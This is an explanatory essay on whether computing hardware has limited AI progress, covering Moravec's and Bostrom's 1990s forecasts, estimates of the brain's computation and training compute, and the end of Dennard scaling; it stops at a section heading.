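# Routes to cheap high-performance computing, and whether hardware limits advanced AI

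## What does it mean for hardware to be a bottleneck for AI?

The inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) research include computer hardware, people, ideas and data. Hardware is the bottleneck when adding it would speed progress more than adding any other input. Researchers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether hardware is the bottleneck for AI.

In the late 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec each argued that hardware had held AI back but would soon stop doing so. Bostrom made the case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which he first wrote in 1997 and extended with postscripts until 2008. Moravec, who had worked on computer vision since the early 1970s, made it in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Both estimated how much computation the brain's work requires, then used the rate at which computers were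 improving to project when they would reach that level. They also argued that AI had disappointed in the 1970s and 1980s because its machines managed only about a million operations per second, roughly the processing power of an insect.

Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, thought instead that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

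### Operations, instructions and FLOP/s

Bostrom measures computing speed in operations per second, which counts all the elementary steps a computer performs, such as adding two numbers or moving one out of memory. Moravec uses MIPS, millions of instructions per second. If one instruction is one operation, his figure of 100 million MIPS for the brain equals 10¹⁴ operations per second. The usual unit today, FLOP/s, counts only arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. A teraflop/s is 10¹² FLOP/s, a petaflop/s 10¹⁵ and an exaflop/s 10¹⁸.

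These units are less precise than they look. In the peer comments on Moravec's paper, Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS figures vary with the test program and the processor's design, since one instruction on one machine may do the work of several on another. Moravec replied that the standard test suites he used usually agreed to within a factor of two. That answers the objection reasonably well for ordinary computers, but not for specialised machines. By his own estimate, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a 3 million MIPS machine when it played chess and to one of about a thousand MIPS at anything else.

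FLOP/s figures depend on how many bits each number occupies. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, can do 317 petaflop/s on 64-bit numbers, 20 exaflop/s on 8-bit numbers and 40 exaflop/s on 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The fastest of these rates is more than a hundred times the slowest, on the same chips. The figures also depend on the task. TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, scores machines only on how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the list, reaches 2.198 exaflop/s on that test, about 80 per cent of the theoretical peak given in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). On a second test, which depends much more on memory, it reaches 22 petaflop/s, a hundredth as much (TOP500, 2026). Sandberg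 seems right to conclude that comparisons between very different systems in these units are accurate to within an order of magnitude, and that arguments using them must hold despite errors of that size.

### Which input sets the pace

Suppose the rate of progress in AI depends on computing power *C*, the number of researchers *L* and the available data *D*. Hardware is the bottleneck if a one per cent rise in *C* raises that rate more than a one per cent rise in *L* or *D* would. Economists call the formula that links inputs to output a production function, and the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec for one.

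Hanson and Moravec (1998) debated this question in a published exchange. Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If progress depended on the computer on the typical researcher's desk, he argued, a funder could speed AI up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. He asked whether Moravec would endorse that.

Moravec answered with a hypothetical project of 1,000 researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a 100-MIPS workstation that costs the same again. He assumed that the price of computing halves every year and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. That millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings, so the hardware would be ready in year 20. Dismissing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest would move the date to year 19, and dismissing seven-eighths would move it to year 17. Keeping only ten people, each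 with a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, would move it to year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and therefore on making enough attempts.

Moravec claimed only that computing power was the "pacing factor" for AI under the conditions of 1998. He granted that other bottlenecks would emerge if a few researchers suddenly got an enormous machine. Hanson replied that the model still didn't specify how many trials were needed, what each would cost, or how the rate of successful trials varied with staff and machines. He added the awkward implication that, if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

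Bostrom makes a different kind of claim about early AI, that it could not have succeeded on the machines of the 1970s whatever ideas anyone had. This treats hardware as a threshold and says little about the pace of progress on either side of it. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom 2000) lists three such requirements: hardware, software, and input and output devices, which Bostrom thought were already available. A field can meet the hardware requirement and still wait decades for the software, or fall short of it and still progress faster with each new machine. The threshold claim is less secure than a claim about pace because it assumes that the estimate of the brain's computation is close to the minimum any method would need, and a sufficiently clever program might need far less.

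### Running, training and inventing

AI uses computation in three ways. Running a system takes a certain number of operations per second for as long as the system is in use. Training it, which means adjusting its internal settings on examples until it performs well, takes a certain total number of operations, so a slow machine can do it given enough time. Researchers also use computation to find out what to build, including in all the experiments that fail.

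Comparisons with the brain estimate the computing power needed to run an AI program. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ operations per second, a computer of that speed could in principle run a program that does the same work in real time. The comparison doesn't directly show how much computation it would take to produce the program. Bostrom imagined a machine that learned as a child does, from adults and its surroundings. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, twenty years of such learning would take about 6 × 10²² operations. To finish within a month, a laboratory would need a computer about 240 times faster than the one that runs the finished program.

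Moravec called this separation "decoupling training from use". Each animal has to learn for itself, but a trained program can be copied. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than anything that fits inside a robot, to process the training examples and pass the resulting settings on to many smaller machines. There could then be enough cheap hardware to run an AI system long before anyone could afford to train one. A company might also manage to train a system but lack the machines to serve everyone who wants it.

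The computing needed for research is the hardest to estimate, and it may exceed the other requirements. Moravec's low estimate for the brain assumes very efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time instead of simulating each one. Bostrom pointed out that unless researchers can work out those shortcuts on small pieces of brain, they may first have to simulate a whole brain neuron by neuron. They would then learn how to run human-level AI with less computing only after they had already built it.

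Memory and the connections between chips can also be bottlenecks. Bostrom considered memory but did not expect it to be the limit. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, passes a signal about a hundred times a second and stores perhaps one byte, so a neuron-by-neuron simulation needs about a hundred operations per second for every byte of memory. Computers had historically offered about one byte for each operation per second, so a computer fast enough for the simulation would have more than enough memory. The argument depends on that historical ratio. It also assumes that the processor can reach its memory quickly, which Bostrom did not discuss. He did remark in a 1998 postscript that the number of connections between chips had been a bottleneck for neural networks in hardware.

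### What Moore's law says

Both forecasts rest on Moore's law, a name used for at least three claims. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years. Others have used the name to mean that processor speed doubles, or that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles.

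Bostrom's main text opens with the version of Moore's law about speed, but in a note he pointed out two ambiguities in the law. The first is the doubling time, for which people quoted anything from one year to two. Growth over *t* years with a doubling time of *d* years is 2 raised to the power *t*/*d*, so a decade gives a factor of about 1,000 if *d* is one year, 100 if it is eighteen months, and 32 if it is two years. The second is the quantity that doubles. Density and speed had risen together until then, so the difference had hardly mattered, but Bostrom expected that computing power might in future grow by means other than smaller transistors. He proposed redefining Moore's law in terms of computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, or price-performance. By 2000 he thought the change was becoming important, since IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer was to get its speed from many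 processors working in parallel rather than from dramatically faster ones.

His examples show how the measure works. In December 1997 the US government had a machine on order that would perform 3 × 10¹² operations per second for $94 million, or about 32,000 operations per second per dollar. Ten months later it had ordered one that would perform 10¹³ for $85 million, or about 118,000 per dollar. Price-performance rose by a factor of 3.7 between the two orders, and calculating this doesn't require knowing the transistor density or the speed of a single processor.

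### Whose computer?

When computers will match the brain depends on whether we mean the fastest computer in the world, the best one an AI laboratory can afford, or one that costs $1,000. Bostrom estimated when the fastest computer would match the brain, then allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get comparable hardware. Moravec thought the fastest computer was nearly irrelevant. He argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available at much lower cost, so machines with human-like performance would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. David Villa objected in the peer comments that somebody might well pay $20 million just to prove it could be done.

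Moravec changed his assumption about what computer would be available for AI several times, by his own account because he kept lowering his estimate of what anyone would spend on it. In 1974 he pictured a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, with a million microprocessors wired together for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he expected to need a supercomputer of the kind that weapons laboratories owned. He switched to a $10,000 computer in the mid-1980s and a $1,000 one in the 1990s.

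That opinion has not lasted. In the 1990s the few supercomputers went mainly to weapons designers and codebreakers. In November 2026 only 27 new systems entered the TOP500 list, the fewest since it began in 1993. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) attributes this to new hardware going to AI data centres, which are mostly absent from the ranking. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest known AI data centres together hold the equivalent of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 accelerators (chips built for highly parallel arithmetic). The two biggest sites account for about 2.1 million of these. The figures do not convert directly into the ranking's 64-bit FLOP/s, because AI work uses shorter number formats. Still, Bostrom used the top of the list as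 a ceiling on the computing power an AI laboratory could get, and it no longer is one.

The three machines also matter for different kinds of computation. The hardware a laboratory can afford limits its training and research, while the price of a small machine matters more for how many people can run the resulting system.

### The physical floor, and the routes towards it

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computation. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer that erased one bit per operation at 10¹⁴ operations per second could, in principle, run on less than a millionth of a watt.

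Real machines use far more energy than this limit. Tom's Hardware reports that LineShine draws 42.22 megawatts, which works out to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per 64-bit operation, over six billion times the limit for one bit. Each operation erases many bits, so the true gap is smaller, but even if it erased several thousand, the machine would still use about a million times the minimum energy. The limit strictly holds for very slow erasure (faster erasure takes more energy), and a computer that avoided erasing information could in theory go below it.

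The distance to the floor does not tell anyone how to cover it. Bostrom thought that Moore's law would lose its credibility as a forecasting tool long before absolute limits came into play, and gave it about fifteen years. For anything later, he wrote, one has to look at what is physically feasible. The two papers between them named these hardware routes:

| Route | The idea | Named by |
|---|---|---|
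| Finer lithography | Print smaller circuits with shorter-wavelength light, x-rays or electron beams | Both |
| Stacked layers | Build chips upwards as well as outwards | Bostrom |
| New materials | Replace silicon with, for example, gallium arsenide | Bostrom |
| Single-electron devices | Switch by the interference of electron waves, which works better at smaller sizes | Moravec |
| Parallel machines | Connect many moderately fast processors | Both |
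| Computers linked over the internet | Borrow idle time on volunteers' machines | Bostrom |
| Evolvable hardware | Let circuits adapt around their own faults, so that much larger chips become practical | Bostrom |
| Molecular computing | Make switches from single molecules, or place every atom by design | Both |
| Quantum computing | Compute with superpositions of many memory states at once | Both |

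Neither author's argument depended on the more exotic technologies on the list. Bostrom gave molecular nanotechnology and quantum computing one sentence in a note, as things to consider "in the longer term". He also left internet computing out of his figures and counted it only as an extra reason to expect growth to continue, although one project of the time hoped to get 10¹³ operations per second from a hundred thousand volunteers. He was confident because the list was varied and because the trend had already continued through the changes from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The failure of any one successor to integrated circuits would therefore not have to end the trend.

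Moravec was more excited by the exotic devices, but just as firm that humanlike robots would probably arrive without molecular or quantum computers. He expected existing chip techniques to last about another decade. His forecast still relied partly on new physics, because he expected components based on electron interference to start replacing ordinary chips towards the end of that decade, perhaps steepening the trend. After describing this change, he predicted that home computers would reach brain-scale power before 2030.

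## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Moravec's and Bostrom's forecasts depend on a figure for the brain's processing power, which nobody can measure directly. Brains don't execute instructions, so every estimate takes something researchers can measure, such as the number of synapses or the brain's energy use, and converts it into the operations a computer would need. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* surveys the published estimates, which range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Much of that spread comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's detail a computer would have to copy.

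### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it does a job that robot vision programs also do. Its output travels to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each carrying information about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec estimated that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina handles about ten images per second, so matching it would take 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.

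The last step is loose. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), a book chapter with the same calculation, describes the retina as less than a square centimetre and half a millimetre thick, which fits any brain-to-retina volume ratio above 30,000. Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue roughly matched Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it. This is weak support, since a hundredth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

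In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Sandberg objected that the retina is a poor sample of the brain because it is highly optimised, has a fairly uniform structure, and must be flat to do its job. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may fit much more computing into the same space.

Sandberg also thought that Moravec should have scaled by number of neurons instead of by volume. The retina has about 10⁸ neurons and the brain, on Sandberg's figures, has 10¹¹ to 10¹², so the factor should be between 1,000 and 10,000. He concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but using this smaller factor lowers the estimate to between 10¹² and 10¹³ operations per second.

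Moravec defended scaling by volume rather than by neuron count. He argued that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, because both options take the same materials and energy. He therefore expected brains to get as much computation as possible out of each unit of volume, however many neurons that takes. He conceded that the retina is atypical, but didn't know whether this made his estimate of 10¹⁴ too high or too low. It would be too high if evolution packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue, which it may have done because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. But evolution may also have been freer to find better designs for tissue that doesn't have to be transparent, in which case the estimate would be too low.

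### Counting signals

Sandberg offered a second estimate that doesn't rely on the retina. He grouped the cortex's 30 billion cells into about 10⁸ columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links, and at 100 signals per second each, they carry 10¹⁶ signals per second. At one instruction per signal, that is a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting switching events isn't a useful way to measure computation, because the same number of events can produce very different amounts of useful work depending on how the parts are arranged.

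Bostrom used Moravec's figure as his lower estimate and got his upper one by counting signals at individual synapses. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, an average of 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need to copy that redundancy. He expected the cortex to be, if anything, more redundant than the retina, since evolution has presumably optimised simple tasks like edge detection better than higher thought.

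The brain's energy supply limits how many signals it can send. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle assumed that about 10 of the brain's 25 watts go to useful computation. A nerve impulse on an insulated fibre jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart, and each jump discharges and recharges a stretch of membrane that behaves like a capacitor. The energy per jump is ½*CV*², which is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for a capacitance *C* of 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage *V* of 0.11 volts, so 10 watts can power about 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

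To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses along a signal's path. People can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses, and he guessed that the signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time. That gives one synapse per millimetre, and so at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second. Combining this with a synapse count and his own retina calculation, he estimated that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second.

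Merkle's method is a useful check on the others because it doesn't require a firing rate. Bostrom's assumptions imply 5 × 10¹⁶ signals per second, which would take 250 watts at Merkle's energy per signal, ten times what the whole brain uses. Unless synapses are much closer together than Merkle supposed, Bostrom's average of 100 signals per second per synapse is too high.

In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that about 10¹⁶ calculations a second would provide a functional equivalent of all the brain's regions. He based this on simulations of the retina, the auditory system and the cerebellum, which suggested 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and chose a higher figure to be safe. He has apparently since lowered his estimate to 10¹⁴, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

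### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough attempt to sort out these estimates. Carlsmith wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), explains four ways to estimate this number.

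The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model how brain cells signal to one another. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and neurons that fire 0.1 to 1 times per second, which means 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per crossing, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The same total, divided among 10¹¹ neurons, gives each one 100 to a million FLOP/s for working out whether to fire. He thinks the top of this range allows for more detail than many computational neuroscientists would consider necessary.

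He uses a firing rate a hundred to a thousand times lower than Bostrom's or Sandberg's, which accounts for much of the difference between their results.

| Estimate | Connections | Signals per second on each | Operations per signal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, synapse count | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Sandberg, cortical columns | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
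| Carlsmith | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

With Carlsmith's firing rates, Bostrom's calculation would give between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵, not far above Moravec's figure.

The mechanistic range could still be wrong in either direction. Carlsmith expected learning to fit within it but called this a significant source of uncertainty. He also mentioned a deep neural network trained to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron. If modelling every neuron took as much computation as this network, the whole brain might need 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch, so modelling each neuron may waste computation. He found the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

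The functional method, which Moravec used, takes a part of the brain whose work computers can already do and scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Carlsmith found that the scaling factor from the retina to the whole brain could be anything from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Sandberg and Moravec argued about this choice. Depending on which measure is used, Moravec's figure for the retina is compatible with anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain.

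Neural-network models of the retina give a much higher estimate. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates motion, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to different lighting. Researchers have trained deep networks to predict the firing of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Multiplying by 1,000 at the low end and a million at the high end gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

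Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low. The amount of computation the models need depends heavily on image size and on how they would scale up to a million cells, and nobody has shown that a program using less computation couldn't make the same predictions. But the models suggest that Moravec based his estimate on a retina simpler than the real one.

Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images per second. His middle case assumes that a network would need 100 times as much computation to match a person, and that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions give estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he describes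 the inputs as "very made-up".

The limit method calculates how many FLOP/s the brain's 20 watts could power at the Landauer limit. The result is about 7 × 10²¹ if each operation erases one bit, and about 10¹⁹ if it erases as many as today's multiplier circuits do. These figures aren't strict upper bounds, because the brain need not work by anything like floating-point arithmetic, and a computation can in theory erase very few bits. Several of the experts were still confident that the brain's work would take far fewer FLOP/s than the limit allows.

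The communication method compares traffic inside the brain with traffic inside a computer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano judged the brain's communication capacity to be no better than that of a single V100, an Nvidia accelerator, which would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and didn't check either estimate.

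Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgements. In the full report, he warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

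### Equivalent in what sense?

Carlsmith avoids calling any of these numbers the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. He compares the question to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river, or the fewest that would do, but the steel bridge itself doesn't contain any particular number of bricks. Likewise, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could be enough to match a brain even if a more efficient program could do it with a thousandth of that.

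The answer also depends on whether we measure the computer needed to imitate a person or how fast a person can do a computer's work. Moravec estimated that imitating a person would take 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second), but that a person doing general-purpose calculation performs less than one instruction per second, a difference of at least 14 orders of magnitude.

Copying a brain's internal workings, rather than just matching its abilities, would take a different amount of computation. AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Bostrom, in their 2008 study of whole brain emulation, estimated 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a model of the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that includes their metabolism. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers still don't know which of these details matter.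 They also find that memory capacity and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. Bostrom had expected processing speed to be the limit.

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 haven't narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from the same number but raises it to 10²⁴ FLOP per year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. It allows for an error of two orders of magnitude either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit and says the question "has no canonical answer".

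*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, from 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The lower figure corresponds to 86 billion neurons, each requiring 1,000 FLOP a thousand times per second. That rate is close to the fastest a neuron can fire, and at least a thousand times the average rate that Carlsmith considers plausible. The result is therefore a better guide to the brain's theoretical maximum than to its typical computation per second.

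### From running a brain to training one

These figures estimate the computation needed to run a brain-like system. Training one would take far more, because it means running the system many times. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

Training compute can also be compared with the computation a brain does over part of a human life. A brain that does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, which is 20 and 500 times as many. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, it performs 10²⁶ operations in the same period. GPT-4's training then took a fifth as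 many operations as the brain, and Grok 4's took five times as many.

AI companies can now afford about as much computation as a person's learning seems to involve, unless the brain's requirements are well above Carlsmith's central estimate. But using that much computation doesn't guarantee that a system will learn what a person learns. GPT-4 could recall more facts than any human, yet it couldn't do many jobs that an ordinary adult can. Its training methods may have got less out of each operation than the brain does, and it learned mostly from text, without a body or anything like a childhood. A newborn also starts with a brain layout and ways of learning supplied by evolution.

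Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for these differences in a 2020 draft report. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She combined forecasts of prices and spending with several "anchors", or biological reference points for training compute. The lifetime anchor is the calculation above, which she adjusted upwards and gave only about 5 per cent of the weight. The evolution anchor is the computation done by every nervous system since the first neurons appeared, about 10⁴¹ operations. It assumes that AI researchers would have to repeat evolution's whole search, even though their search, unlike evolution's, is aimed at intelligence.

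Most of Cotra's weight went to the neural-network anchors. These assume a network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, then use trends in machine learning to estimate how many training examples a network of that size would need. The cost of each example depends on what Cotra calls the horizon length: how long the system has to work before its trainers can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Total training compute is then

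FLOP/s to run the system × horizon length in seconds × number of examples.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s needs 10¹³ examples to train. If each attempt takes one second to judge, as it might for predicting the next word, training takes 10²⁸ operations, or 20 times Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. If each attempt lasts a million seconds, about twelve days, training takes 10³⁴ operations, or 20 million times that estimate.

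GPT-4 already had more than enough training compute by the plain lifetime calculation, but Grok 4 still falls short of the evolution anchor by a factor of about 200 trillion. The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, whereas Carlsmith's mechanistic range spans four. Even a perfect measurement of the brain's processing power would leave most of the uncertainty about training, because that uncertainty comes from not knowing how efficiently a machine can learn.

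## How far has shrinking silicon circuits gone?

Most of the growth that Moravec and Bostrom extrapolated came from printing ever smaller circuits on silicon. Manufacturers have shrunk circuits much further than many engineers of the 1990s expected. But since the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors has no longer raised clock speeds much, and a large share of the recent gains in AI chips has come from design changes.

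### Why smaller transistors were cheaper and faster

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, lets current flow between two others. Manufacturers print all the transistors on a silicon wafer together, so the wafer's cost depends mainly on its area and the number of processing steps, and hardly on how many transistors it holds. If each transistor takes up half as much area, it costs about half as much.

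In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out how to shrink transistors so that they also switch faster, without overheating the chip. If designers divide both the voltage and every dimension of a transistor by *k*, the electric field inside it stays the same, because the field is voltage divided by distance. Electrons then move as fast as before but have less far to go, so the transistor switches *k* times faster.

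Each switch uses energy proportional to *CV*², where *C* is capacitance and *V* is voltage. Capacitance depends on the gate's area divided by the thickness of its insulation, so it falls by a factor of *k*. *V*² falls by *k*², which means the energy per switch falls by *k*³. Since the transistor switches *k* times as often, its power falls by *k*². But *k*² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so power per unit of area doesn't change.

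This is called Dennard scaling. If *k* is 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and can do about 2.8 times as much work per second using the same power.

### Why voltages stopped falling

The rule fails if the voltage can't keep falling, and it can't because transistors never switch off completely. Current flows freely when the gate is above a certain threshold voltage. Below the threshold, the current in an ideal transistor at room temperature falls tenfold for every 60-millivolt drop in gate voltage. Shrinking the transistor doesn't improve that figure, which depends on temperature. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, designers have to lower the threshold too, and each 60-millivolt reduction multiplies the leakage current by ten. Thinner insulation adds to the leakage because electrons can tunnel through it.

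*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects figures on how quickly leakage grew in CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit. When the smallest features on a chip were about 1 micrometre across, leakage used about 0.01 per cent as much power as switching. At about 0.1 micrometres, it used about 10 per cent as much. Industry roadmaps of the early 2000s predicted that leakage would soon use more power than switching.

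Designers responded by largely holding the voltage steady, which avoided the worst of the leakage but gave up the other half of Dennard's bargain:

| Quantity | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × *k*² | × *k*² |
| Energy per switch | ÷ *k*³ | ÷ *k* |
| Power per unit of area, same clock speed | ÷ *k* | × *k* |
| Power per unit of area, clock *k* times faster | unchanged | × *k*² |

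If voltage stays fixed as transistors shrink, a chip produces more heat per unit of area even at the same clock speed. Clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz, far below what chipmakers had projected in their roadmaps. Nvidia's H100 accelerator, released in 2022, runs at 1.83 gigahertz, slower than the fastest desktop processors of 2003.

Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that. Over a decade, the earlier rate gives about a hundredfold gain and the later rate about a thirteenfold one.

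### What the earlier warnings got right

Moravec described a first wave of warnings, in the mid-1970s, that circuits could not shrink much further. Chips then held about ten thousand components, and their finest details were approaching 3 micrometres, not much more than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Engineers worried that random variation in the number of impurity atoms would spoil most components, that wires would interfere with one another, that heat would build up and that radiation would corrupt small memory cells. The industry solved these problems with shorter-wavelength light, more precise ways of implanting impurities, better insulators, lower voltages and non-radioactive packaging. Moravec argued that these solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, but that engineers busy perfecting existing processes had hardly noticed them.

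The second wave of warnings came in 1996, when major newspapers and scientific magazines reported that progress might be a decade from ending. Circuit features were nearing 0.1 micrometres. The articles warned that electrons would soon tunnel out of transistors, that wiring would crowd out the components and slow the signals, that heat was increasing, and that a new plant would cost a billion dollars. Moravec thought the cost was a sign of healthy competition, since cheaper plants could still make the same chips in smaller quantities. He also thought the articles left out new devices that were ready to take over.

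The 1996 warnings about leakage and heat were correct, and the two problems ended Dennard scaling about ten years later. The warnings about wiring were also sound. By 2004, wires accounted for about half of a processor's switching power, according to one measurement that Ho and colleagues cite, and they think the share has probably grown since. Transistors have shrunk, but a millimetre of wire still takes about as much charge as it ever did. These problems did not stop chips from gaining transistors, though. The largest processors had several million in 1996, and the H100 has 80 billion.

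Moravec was right about that, and right that laboratories already had some of the answers, but he was wrong about which ones. He put most hope in single-electron devices, which he said would work at room temperature once they shrank to about 0.01 micrometres. He thought they promised more than a thousand times the density of the circuits of his day and possibly a thousand times the speed. No manufacturer has replaced ordinary transistors with them. His argument from the 1970s also had a weakness that was hard to see in 1998. One of the remedies he listed was lowering the voltage, which the industry would soon be unable to do much further.

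Bostrom wrote that "present silicon technology" would reach its physical limit in about 2007. Taken literally, this was a very good forecast. By then the silicon dioxide film that insulated a transistor's gate was only about five atoms thick. In 2007 Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator, which can be thicker without weakening the gate's control over the current. Bostrom also listed several ways past the limit. Finer lithography and extra layers have both mattered a great deal, but gallium arsenide didn't replace silicon in mainstream processors.

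### New light, new shapes and stacked chips

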